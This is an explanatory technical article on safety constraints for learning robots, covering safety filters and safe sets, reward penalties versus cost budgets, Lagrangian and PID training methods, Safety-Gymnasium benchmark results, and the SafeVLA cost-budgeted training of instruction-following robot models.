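# Safety constraints in the training and runtime monitoring of autonomous robots

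## Goals, limits and monitors: the basic ideas

An autonomous robot uses sensor data to choose its own movements. Its designers give it a goal, such as carrying a box across a warehouse, but some things must not happen along the way, such as running into somebody. A safety constraint is a rule against such an event, stated precisely enough for a computer to apply. Designers can apply it during training, at runtime, or both. During training, the robot learns to act within the constraint. At runtime, a separate monitor checks each action just before the robot carries it out and overrides any that would violate the constraint.

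Constraints matter more for robots that learn, because learned behaviour is hard to reason about. When a neural network picks the actions, its behaviour comes from training data, and nobody can write down in advance what it will do in every situation. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that this makes mathematical safety proofs difficult in industry, and that testing can't easily replace them because the rare situations that matter most may take an impractical amount of operating time to occur.

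### The control loop and the reward

Every autonomous robot repeats a loop in which its sensors produce an observation, it chooses an action, its motors carry the action out, and its sensors measure the result. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and it is usually a trained neural network. "Planner" is a broader term for the part that proposes actions to achieve the robot's goal. A planner can be a learned policy, a search program or a language model.

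Take a cart that drives in a straight line towards a wall. It can speed up or brake at up to 2 metres per second squared (m/s²), and it picks a new action every tenth of a second.

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, describes it as a set of states, a set of actions, a numerical reward after each action, and a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ with reward $r$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. The cart's state needs only its distance to the wall and its speed. It needs both because a cart standing still 2.5 m from the wall and a cart moving at 3 m/s at the same distance have very different chances of hitting it. The motor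 and brakes count as part of the environment, since no choice of action can make the brakes stronger.

Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the target as

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The sum runs over one episode, a single run of the task from its starting state $s_0$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the random outcomes possible when the robot follows policy $\pi$. Murphy notes that the probabilities needed to compute this average are usually unknown. So the learner runs many episodes, often in a simulator, and shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher total reward.

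The designer has to express every goal through that one number, the reward. In the textbook chapter's example, a robot collects empty cans and receives +1 per can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it, so one rescue cancels out the reward for three cans. If searching on a low battery brings in enough extra cans, the best policy under this reward includes getting stranded now and then. That is tolerable for a flat battery, but much less so when the penalized event is a collision.

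### Failure, and the states from which failure is unavoidable

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) starts from a failure set, the states that must never occur. For the cart, these are the states in which its front has passed the face of the wall, so the distance $d$ is negative. Stopping just as it touches the wall doesn't count as a failure. The paper describes the failure set with a safety margin, a number that is negative exactly when the state is a failure. The cart's margin is $d$.

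Staying out of the failure set at this instant is a weak requirement. Hsu and colleagues give the case of a drone that hasn't hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. What a designer needs is the safe set, the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure for ever. For most robots the safe set is very hard to compute. For the cart it takes one line of school physics. A cart moving at speed $v$ and braking at 2 m/s² travels $v^2/(2 \times 2) = v^2/4$ metres before it stops, so it is in the safe set when

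$$v^2 \le 4d$$

At 2.5 m from the wall and 3 m/s, the cart needs 2.25 m to stop, so it is safe, with 0.25 m to spare. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for another tenth of a second, it covers 0.31 m and reaches 3.2 m/s, at which speed it needs 2.56 m to stop. The cart is still 2.19 m from the wall, but a crash is now certain. Even with full braking, it will hit the wall at about 1.2 m/s.

The spare distance in this calculation, $d - v^2/4$, is the cart's safety value: the worst safety margin that lies ahead if the robot does everything it can to stay safe from now on. It was +0.25 m before the extra tenth of a second and −0.37 m after it. A state is in the safe set when its safety value is not negative. The general definition, which Hsu and colleagues take from the theory of pursuit games, refers to itself:

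$$V(x) = \min\left\{ g(x),\ \max_{u} \min_{w} V\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \right\}$$

In this formula, $g(x)$ is the safety margin in state $x$, and $f(x,u,w)$ is the next state after action $u$ and disturbance $w$, which represents wind, worn motors or errors in the model. The value of a state is the smaller of its current margin and the value of the best next state the robot can guarantee under the worst disturbance. A computer can solve the equation over a grid of states by working backwards from the end of a long time horizon. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six, while a humanoid has dozens.

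### Monitors, filters and fallbacks

A monitor is a component that checks whether a state or proposed action is safe while the robot is running. It is separate from the planner. A monitor that can also change or replace the actions it rejects is a safety filter. The fallback is the action or controller that takes over after a rejection. An override is any instance in which the filter changes the planner's action.

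If the cart is again at 2.5 m and 3 m/s and the planner requests acceleration, the filter predicts the result, calculates a safety value of −0.37 m, and rejects the action. Coasting is also unsafe, because after 0.1 s the cart would be 2.2 m away and would need 2.25 m to stop. The filter must therefore brake now, and how hard it brakes depends on its design. A filter that switches to a full-braking fallback leaves the cart at 2.21 m and 2.8 m/s after 0.1 s, with its 0.25 m of slack intact. A filter that chooses the permissible action closest to the planner's request brakes at only about 0.33 m/s², which uses up nearly all the slack and keeps most of the speed.

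Hess and colleagues work through almost the same problem, but with stronger brakes (5 m/s²) and a controller that never reacts to the obstacle. The cart starts 8 m away at 6 m/s. Their switching filter does nothing until the cart reaches the edge of the safe set, then brakes as hard as it can. A smoother type of filter, built on a control barrier function, starts earlier and brakes more gently. If the planner keeps driving the robot towards the edge of the safe set, hard switching can also cause chattering, in which control flips back and forth between planner and fallback.

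Hsu and colleagues prove that filters in general can keep a robot safe indefinitely by checking one step at a time, provided two conditions hold. The fallback must be able to keep the robot safe from its starting state, and the monitor must pass an action only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe afterwards. The fallback is then available after every step, whatever the planner proposes next, and the filter can use it if the next action fails the check. The filter only has to keep the fallback available and may never use it.

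An action that passes the monitor's test must be safe, but one that fails may also be safe. A monitor that rejects many safe actions is called conservative. Some of this conservatism arises because many monitors don't have a formula like the cart's, so they simulate the fallback for a short time ahead and check whether it ends safely. In a second version of the example by Hess and colleagues, the filter simulates only 1.5 seconds ahead. With brakes of 5 m/s², it can confirm a stop only from speeds up to 7.5 m/s, so it rejects any higher speed even if the obstacle is a kilometre away.

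The choice of fallback also limits which states a filter can allow. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) defines these as the states from which one particular backup policy can recover, which may exclude states from which another policy could. A cart whose fallback brakes at a gentle 1 m/s² needs 4.5 m to stop from 3 m/s, so its filter would have intervened long before the 2.5 m mark. The basic filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) monitors the same quantity as the cart's filter. The paper calls it the stopping margin, meaning the room left if braking began now. When the margin falls below a threshold, the filter blends braking into the policy's command at a fixed ratio.

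Stopping is always a sound fallback for a cart, but not always for a walking robot. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines whether, from a given state, a humanoid can carry out its emergency stop without falling or hitting something.

### Saying what must not happen, and showing that it will not

Two separate jobs hide inside the phrase "making a robot safe". Specification is saying what must not happen. Verification is showing that it won't.

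The cart's specification is $d \ge 0$, which a short calculation verifies. While the cart moves with acceleration $a$, the distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the stopping distance $v^2/4$ changes at rate $va/2$, so the safety value changes at rate $-v - va/2$. Under full braking, $a = -2$ and the two terms cancel, so the safety value stays constant until the cart stops. If the value is zero or more when full braking starts, it therefore never becomes negative. Hess and colleagues cite the general form of this argument, Nagumo's theorem: if a quantity doesn't decrease at the points where it equals zero, the system can't leave the region where it is zero or more.

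Verification by testing is much weaker, at least for rare events. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, gives the calculation for independent trials. After $n$ runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below roughly $3/n$. After fifty clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 5.8% at that confidence level. Getting the bound below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean runs, and the tester would need to repeat them whenever the policy or the conditions changed.

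A proof, however, covers only what somebody specified. If a person steps between the cart and the wall, the calculation above remains true but the cart still runs the person over, because the failure set included only the wall. Similarly, Gao and colleagues point out that an exact check of a rule written in formal logic doesn't guarantee that the robot has matched the rule's terms correctly to the scene. A robot whose camera misses a person can pass an exact check of "do not enter an occupied area". Hess and colleagues therefore treat listing hazards as outside the filter's job. Defining the operational design domain, the conditions under which the guarantee is supposed to hold, is also outside it. For the cart, those conditions might be a dry floor, an empty track and working brakes.

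The specification must also state how strong the safety guarantee is. A robust guarantee covers every disturbance within stated bounds, while a probabilistic one allows a small probability of failure. Hsu and colleagues think a probabilistic guarantee suits a robot vacuum cleaner but are wary of using one for cars, where the most dangerous events are often so improbable that they hardly affect a statistical assessment.

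### Three places for the limit

Suppose the designers want the cart to arrive quickly without hitting the wall. They can penalize collisions in the reward, cap them with a separate budget, or use a filter to block actions that would cause them.

The simplest approach is to include a penalty for unsafe outcomes in the reward. Suppose a crash subtracts 100 points, and hurrying earns two extra points per run but causes a crash on 1% of runs. A policy that hurries loses an average of one point per run to crashes, so it still comes out one point ahead, and reinforcement learning will favour it. The training is working correctly, since hurrying scores higher under this reward. With these values, hurrying increases the average reward as long as the crash risk stays below 2%. Discouraging it at a 1% risk would take a penalty above 200 points, or above 500 for a shortcut that earns five extra points.

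The right penalty depends on how much a policy can gain by taking risks, which designers rarely know before training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a flaw in the method wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. A penalty sets how much performance must improve to justify a given violation, but it doesn't specify the limit the designers want, so lowering it can relax the requirement under the appearance of routine tuning. They also give a small problem in which no fixed penalty works. Any penalty coefficient below 1 produces a solution that ignores the limit, while any coefficient above 1 produces one that stays needlessly far inside it and performs much worse as a result.

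Published driving rewards suggest that the cart's reward values aren't exaggerated. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined nine reward functions from research on self-driving cars. Seven gave a higher score to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to a car that stayed parked. The researchers also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher. Even under the strictest function, that crash rate was about 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One practical reason to avoid a severe penalty is that a beginner policy that crashes a lot may learn simply not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

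A cost budget keeps the two wishes apart. The learner receives a reward for progress and, separately, a cost for unsafe events, and it looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose average cost per episode stays under a fixed amount. With $J_R$ for the expected total reward, $J_C$ for the expected total cost and $b$ for the budget:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le b$$

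This is a constrained Markov decision process. If each crash has a cost of 1, the average cost is the crash rate, and the designers can set an explicit limit, here 0.001, that anyone can check the cart against. The hurrying cart's crash rate is 0.01, ten times the limit, so it is unacceptable however many points it earns.

The budget limits only the average crash rate. A cart that drives with perfect care on nine runs out of ten and hurries on the tenth also has a crash rate of 0.001, so it satisfies the budget, but anyone standing near the wall on the tenth run faces a higher risk than the average. Gao and colleagues stress that a budget on expected cost gives no assurance about any single run, and that sampling errors during training can leave even the average over the limit.

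A filter checks each action the planner proposes. Even if training has made the planner favor speed, the filter allows fast driving only while the cart can still stop. At a distance of 2.5 m and a speed of 3 m/s, it intervenes on every run. The filter needs no information about points or deadlines, so engineers can design it once and use it with different planners.

### What each one requires of the dynamics

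To do this, the filter needs an equation for how the cart moves. A learner working under a penalty or a budget needs only episodes to learn from and a detector that reports crashes. But Hsu and colleagues point out that when the signal only registers whether a failure occurred, the learner has to experience failures to learn from them, which is impractical unless a good simulator can stand in for real hardware. The learner then depends on the simulator's model of the dynamics. If the simulated brakes are better than the real ones, the trained policy will brake too late on the real cart, and its measured crash rate will apply only to the simulated one.

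A filter can guarantee safety only if the dynamics, or at least bounds on them, are specified. The cart's condition $v^2 \le 4d$ assumes braking at 2 m/s². On a wet floor that allows only 1.6 m/s², the cart at 3 m/s needs 2.81 m to stop, so it can't stop within 2.5 m even though the condition classes that state as safe. Even on a dry floor, if the brakes respond a tenth of a second late, the cart rolls another 0.3 m, which exceeds its 0.25 m margin. Designers can allow for the wet floor by always assuming the weaker braking, but this lowers the highest permitted speed at 2.5 m from 3.16 to 2.83 m/s, so the filter will override the planner more often on dry floors too. Hess and colleagues concede that the full guarantee requires complete knowledge of the disturbances and accurate measurement of the state, and that on a real machine a filter can reduce but not eliminate the chance of an uncontrollable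 situation.

Engineers can also train a neural network to estimate the safety value from experience, without equations. Hsu and colleagues report that such networks have been useful in practice, but a filter that relies on one alone does not guarantee safety. As one remedy, they describe using training to produce the fallback, then simulating it at runtime under worst-case disturbances before relying on it. This restores the guarantee but requires a model again.

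Gao and colleagues see the training limit and the filter as complements. A policy trained under a cost budget proposes fewer unsafe actions, so the filter has to intervene less often. However, the policy can still propose an unsafe action, and the budget cannot stop that action at runtime.

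## Safety-Gymnasium: a cost limit written into the training objective

Most research on cost budgets takes place in simulation, where a robot can hit things thousands of times while it learns. The usual test bed is Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots and obstacle courses. Ji, Zhang and colleagues describe it in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) as an extension of Safety Gym, an earlier collection from OpenAI. No runtime monitor checks these robots. The trained policy reflects whatever trade-off the algorithm made between reward and cost during training.

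### The robots, the hazards and the two scores

The robots range from Point, which can only turn and drive forwards or backwards, to Doggo, which has four legs and twelve joints. In the Goal task, the robot drives to a marked spot, and a new spot appears elsewhere as soon as it arrives. In other tasks, it presses buttons, pushes a box or runs a circuit. The obstacles include pillars, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. There are also "hazards", patches of floor that have no physical effect on the robot, so only the cost penalizes crossing them.

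The simulator returns reward and cost separately at every step. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) uses a version of the Goal task in which the reward is the distance gained towards the goal since the last step, plus 1 on arrival. Each step spent touching a pillar adds a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode, so a robot can touch pillars on 2.5% of its steps on average and still comply. The simulator changes the obstacles' positions each episode and often places them between the robot and its goal, so the quickest route tends to incur cost.

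The mathematical problem is the constrained Markov decision process from the previous section, with expected reward $J_R$, expected cost $J_C$ and budget $b$ (many papers write $d$). The expected cost is usually defined as $J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]$, where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. The discount is necessary for the theory, but published scores are usually undiscounted sums of the cost at every step.

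### A penalty that adjusts itself

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a single number, so it can't take a budget directly. The Lagrangian method combines the two scores into one:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the number of reward points deducted per unit of cost. Suppose each policy's score is the smallest value of $L$ that any choice of $\lambda$ can give. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, so raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ and the score falls without limit. If the policy is under budget, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, and the score equals the reward. The policy with the best score is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that keep to the budget, which solves the original problem.

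A training program can't follow this recipe literally. Because $L$ is a straight line in $\lambda$, its minimum always lies at an extreme: zero for a policy under budget, and the largest value allowed for a policy over it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this response "bang-bang". It would throw the learner back and forth between ignoring cost and ignoring reward. The standard method instead moves $\lambda$ a little way downhill after each batch of episodes. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - b)$, which gives the update

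$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - b)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a small learning rate. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a budget of 25, a batch that averages a cost of 45 raises the multiplier by 0.2, and a batch that averages 15 lowers it by 0.1. The policy then takes an ordinary learning step on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and the cycle repeats. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation.

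If the penalty coefficient is learned, the designer doesn't have to guess it. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) show how badly a guess can work. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a safe area narrower than the circle. The robot incurred very high costs when the coefficient was fixed at 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was fixed at 5.

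### Why the cost swings around the budget

The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it reacts late. It climbs as long as the cost is above 25, even while the cost is falling, and peaks when the cost gets back down to 25. The penalty is therefore largest when the policy already meets the limit, so the cost keeps dropping well below it. The multiplier shrinks once the cost is below 25 and reaches its lowest point as the cost rises back through 25 and overshoots again.

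A simplified model captures this. Let $e = J_C - b$ be the excess cost, and suppose the cost falls faster the further $\lambda$ is above the level $\lambda^*$ that would hold it steady:

$$\dot e = -\kappa(\lambda - \lambda^*), \qquad \dot\lambda = \eta e \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \ddot e = -\kappa\eta\, e$$

The constant $\kappa$ measures how strongly the policy responds to the multiplier. The last equation also describes a weight on a frictionless spring, which never settles. Training usually has some damping. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, give the full equation, in which the damping depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint. They also recorded the predicted pattern in a task where Doggo presses buttons, with cost and multiplier rising and falling a quarter of a cycle apart throughout training.

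Existing convergence proofs assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies may exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect. When Stooke and colleagues raised the multiplier's learning rate far enough, the swings disappeared, but the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

### Damping the multiplier, or limiting each update

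Their remedy comes from industrial control, where engineers have long used proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers to hold a temperature or a speed at a set value. The multiplier becomes a sum of three terms:

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\ K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D \max(0,\, J_{C,k} - J_{C,k-1})\Big)$$

The first term, the proportional term, responds to the current excess cost and falls to zero as soon as the cost returns to the limit. In the simplified model, it adds the missing damping, changing the equation to $\ddot e + \kappa K_P \dot e + \kappa\eta\, e = 0$. The middle term is the old running total, which the algorithm also keeps from going negative. The third term responds only while the cost is rising, and it can slow the approach to the limit before any violation occurs. On the button task, with limits from 50 to 200, the proportional term damped the oscillations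 while the reward stayed high. In four Safety Gym tasks, it also reduced the total violation during training over a wide range of learning rates.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) addresses the oscillations by adding an estimator of the disturbances that drive the cost. It also shows that the plain and PID multipliers are special cases of its rule. The method has so far been tested only in simulation.

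Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed, has no multiplier that carries over from one batch to the next. At each update it solves a small constrained problem in the neighbourhood of the current policy $\pi_k$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[A_R(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_C(s,a)]}{1-\gamma} \le b, \qquad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

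The advantages $A_R$ and $A_C$ measure how much more reward or cost an action brings than the current policy would average from the same state. The first condition uses them to estimate the new policy's cost. This estimate relies on states that the current policy visited, so it is accurate only if the new policy behaves similarly. The second condition keeps the two policies similar by limiting a statistical distance $D$ between their action choices. If no nearby policy meets the cost limit, CPO updates the policy solely to reduce cost.

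Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost exceeds the budget by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute size, that the new policy has in any state. The guarantee is real but loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound works out at 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$, so even an $\epsilon_C$ of 0.1 would allow an excess of 140 over a budget of 25.

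CPO performed much better than its bound guaranteed in their experiments, which used five or ten random seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers) per task. In the two tasks with the simplest robot, its cost followed the limit almost exactly. A Lagrangian learner with the same kind of policy update usually met the limit by the end of training but exceeded it earlier. In the circle task, its cost spiked around when the four-legged robot learned to run, because the penalty that had been large enough for a slow robot was too small for a fast one. CPO's advantage did not hold consistently in other tests. Stooke and colleagues note that in OpenAI's own comparison on Safety Gym, the simpler Lagrangian methods did as well or better.

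### What the benchmark scores show

Ji and colleagues' best-known result comes from six velocity tasks, in which simulated walkers, runners and a swimmer earn reward for speed and incur cost for going too fast. They compared PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores cost, with PPO-Lag, which adds the multiplier. PPO-Lag reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45%. Some of the lost reward is unavoidable, since the tasks reward speed and the constraint limits it. The baseline was also extreme, as PPO's four-legged Ant averaged 38 times the cost limit. PPO-Lag's swimmer still exceeded the limit by 11%.

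The navigation tasks, with their random layouts, were harder. In the published scores for 20 of them, PPO-Lag finished over the limit on 6, the PID version on 11 and CPO on 12. Ji and colleagues found that the PID version and CPO fluctuated less than PPO-Lag during training, so smoother training evidently doesn't ensure that the final policy stays within the limit.

The 2023 scores are now out of date, but *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses a cost limit of 25 on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Researchers have also applied the same kind of limit to SafeVLA, a robot model that follows written instructions.

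Newer benchmarks set harder tasks. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built six tasks on the engine of the video game Doom, in which the learner sees only first-person images. They trained six algorithms on three difficulty levels for 500 million steps each, with five seeds. The scores below come from the hardest level of Remedy Rush, where the learner collects health items and incurs a cost for picking up poison.

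| Algorithm | How it treats cost | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 53.16 | 68.27 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed rate | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| PPOLag | Learned multiplier | 8.02 | 9.74 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the observation | 1.17 | 3.50 |
| PPOPID | PID multiplier | 13.51 | 5.14 |
| P3O | Penalty term inside a modified PPO objective | 14.29 | 4.19 |

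Across all the tasks, Tomilin and colleagues judge PPOPID the most effective because it met the limits consistently and usually earned the most reward. PPOLag stayed near the limits but fluctuated around them. Other evidence for PID is weaker. *Saute RL* (2022) reports that PID gave no significant gain over a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safe-learning methods on eight physics-based tasks, with ten seeds and a budget of 25. No method was best across the tasks, and learning to act safely from camera images remained largely unsolved.

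### What an average permits

A cost limit of 25 per episode applies to the mean, so a policy can meet it even if some episodes far exceed 25. If the maximum cost is 1 per step, a robot that spends a 1,000-step episode entirely in contact with a pillar incurs a cost of 1,000, but averaging that episode with 39 cost-free ones gives exactly 25.

Real scores show milder versions of this. *Saute RL* reports the spread of costs as well as the mean for a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. CPO's mean cost was 16.75, well below 25, but one episode in ten had a cost of 53 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of 73 or more. A Lagrangian method had almost the same mean and a similar tail. In the paper's own method, labelled PPOSauté in the table, the robot observes how much of its budget is left, so it can become more careful as the budget runs down during an episode. On the car task,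 this cut the mean cost to 0.22, with no cost in at least 99% of episodes and about 5% less reward than an unconstrained learner. The method didn't transfer reliably to HASARD, where it exceeded the limit in several tasks.

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) report the mean along with the share of episodes over budget and the share of catastrophes, which they define as episodes whose cost is more than four times the budget. They trained PPO-Lag with a budget of 25 on the hardest setting of MetaDrive, a driving simulator. In the final test, 39.2% of episodes were over budget and 31.6% were catastrophes.

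### Low cost through inactivity

A robot can avoid collisions by not moving. In the Remedy Rush scores, PPOCost has by far the lowest cost and almost no reward, so it has learned to leave the items alone. Ji and colleagues report a clearer case, a Doggo navigation task on which the PID method's cost and reward both rounded to zero. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained two algorithms on a task in which a car presses buttons, and neither learned it. One averaged a cost of 4.0, far below the limit of 25, with a return of −1.6. The other had a return of 0.8, with a cost more than twice the limit.

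In September 2026 Tetteh and Fleming measured how much cost depends on movement in a Safety-Gymnasium racing task with a walled track, 200 barriers and seven stages. In 1,000 test episodes with policies from 20 training runs, no car completed the first stage. Across the averages for six training methods, cost correlated at 0.978 with the length of the path driven and at 0.991 with net progress along the track, so the methods with lower cost were largely those whose cars had moved less.

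Much of that correlation comes from two of the six methods, whose cars drove much further than the rest. The other four had nearly equal path lengths, but their average cost still varied by a factor of 2.5, so distance doesn't explain all the variation in cost. Inactivity also complicates the paper's main positive result, which comes from using an image-recognition model to score how desirable each scene looks. Adding those scores to PPO-Lag's reward on the hard MetaDrive setting cut catastrophes from 31.6% to 19.4%, but it also raised the share of episodes with no cost and very little return from 5.2% to 28.6%.

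A cost score is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of task progress from the same episodes. Lower cost is evidence of more careful driving if progress is similar, but if progress has collapsed, it shows only that an idle robot is harmless.

Inactivity can also be temporary. Tomilin and colleagues mapped where a PPOPID learner went during training on the easiest level of Remedy Rush. It first wandered at random, then collected items recklessly, then cut its cost by restricting its movements, and finally learned a route that was both safe and rewarding. On the hardest level, learners can get stuck at the cautious stage. Starting on the easier levels helped. With the same total amount of training, the reward on the hardest level rose from 6.65 to 18.82, while the cost rose from 3.89 to 4.90.

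### A budget of zero

Defenders of cost budgets can answer the complaint about averages by setting the budget to zero. Because cost is never negative, it can average zero only if practically every episode has zero cost, which requires every step in those episodes to be safe. He et al. point out that strictly meeting a limit of zero on expected cost is equivalent to safety in every state the robot visits.

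They also show that standard training doesn't reach zero violations. With a limit of 0.5 on a Safety Gym task, CPO and PPO-Lag both settled at about 0.5. With a limit of zero, both kept violating it after training had converged. He and colleagues attribute the failure to costs that appear only when a violation happens, which becomes rarer as the robot improves. A training batch of 20,000 steps contains 20 episodes, so if a policy touches a hazard in one episode out of a thousand, about 98% of its batches contain no violation to learn from. In addition, with $b = 0$ the update can only raise the multiplier $\lambda$ or leave it unchanged, so $\lambda$ never comes back down if it overshoots.

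A cost limit of −1 eliminated violations for only one of the two algorithms, CPO. No policy can meet that limit, so CPO used all its updates to lower cost and lost a great deal of reward. PPO-Lag behaved much as it had with a limit of zero. He and colleagues then tried adding a cost to every step that brought the robot closer to an obstacle. PPO-Lag came near zero violations with a satisfactory reward, while CPO reached zero but did the task badly.

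Their own method, AutoCost, searches for an additional cost function by training robots under 50 candidates, keeping the 10% that lead to the fewest violations, varying those at random and repeating. The winning function penalizes the robot for being near a hazard, so the learner gets a warning before any violation occurs. With it, both algorithms reached zero measured violations with the Point and Car robots but lost some reward. With Doggo, only PPO-Lag succeeded, because CPO never learned the task.

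Another approach gives each state its own multiplier, so that training can penalize violations more heavily in a dangerous corner than on open floor. A neural network has to produce all these multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this makes the oscillation worse and adds a quadratic penalty to counter it. Whatever the training method, the $3/n$ rule from the previous section still applies when tests find no violations, so after 100 clean episodes the true violation rate could still be about 3%. Some researchers have instead trained robots on the same benchmark with a safety filter switched on, so that avoiding violations doesn't depend on the policy alone.

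## SafeVLA and ShieldVLA: cost limits for robots that follow written instructions

The learners in Safety-Gymnasium start untrained, and each practises one task. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the red block", and outputs robot actions, so a single model can do many tasks. SafeVLA trains such a model under a cost budget like the one described in the previous section. ShieldVLA relies mainly on a learned estimate of the safety value. Both apply the limit only during training, and the finished robot runs without a monitor.

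### What imitation leaves out

Most of these models learn to act by copying. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the usual sequence. Developers begin with networks that have already learned from images and text on the internet. They then fine-tune them on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, often under a person's remote control. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this loss as small as possible:

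$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at step $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has observed up to that step, and $l$ is the instruction. A model that gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9 loses 0.11 points on that step, and one that gives it 0.1 loses 2.3.

The formula has no cost term. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.9 to the demonstrated action and 0.1 to a harmless pause. Moving that 0.1 to an action that knocks over a vase leaves the loss unchanged. Careful demonstrations make careful actions more likely, but the loss doesn't penalize harmful mistakes more than harmless ones.

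Better perception doesn't make up for a missing cost limit. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an imitation-trained model with and without the true position of its target marked in the image. The marks raised its success at finding objects from 58% to 82%, but also raised its safety violations from 14.6 to 23.5 per episode. In a version trained on more data, the marks raised success from 38% to 85% and didn't change the number of violations.

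### SafeVLA: define, provoke, train, test

Zhang and colleagues started from SPOC, a model trained by imitation that drives a simulated wheeled robot with one arm around furnished houses. The robot has two cameras and 20 possible actions, such as driving 20 cm forwards or raising its arm by 2 cm. It has to find an object, pick one up, or do both.

They first defined five hazards precisely enough for the simulator to detect them:

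- Corner: the robot collides in a spot where it can reach little of the surrounding floor.
- Blind spot: it collides with something that is out of view now but was in view shortly before.
- Fragile collection: it touches and disturbs an object in a tight cluster of movable things.
- Critical point: it disturbs a precariously placed object. The simulator finds these by giving every object a tiny push and noting which ones move.
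- Dangerous equipment: it touches and disturbs an item on a list that includes gas, handsaws and grenades.

Each violation has a cost of 1. If a violation unfolds over several steps, as when the robot bumps a table and a knife falls to the floor, the cost is counted at the last step.

Zhang and colleagues built a set of tasks called Safety-CHORES, using 150,000 computer-generated houses and a library of 800,000 objects, to give the robot violations to learn from. In one video on the *SafeVLA* project page, a robot without safety training has to find a bowl and hold it. It shoves a cooler across the floor, scatters billiard balls and repeatedly rams a drawer with its arm before completing the task. When Zhang and colleagues used the same training method in one-room scenes without the hazardous scenes, the cost of finding an object was 5.0 per episode, compared with 1.9 with the full training,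 and the success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

Training used the Lagrangian method, with one multiplier on the sum of the five costs. The budget was based on FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes the same SPOC model with reinforcement learning on task reward alone. FLaRe's cost for finding objects settled at 11.6 per episode, and the budget was 20% of that, or 2.3. The limit is therefore a fraction of the cost incurred by a robot trained without constraints, and is not based on how many breakages a household would accept.

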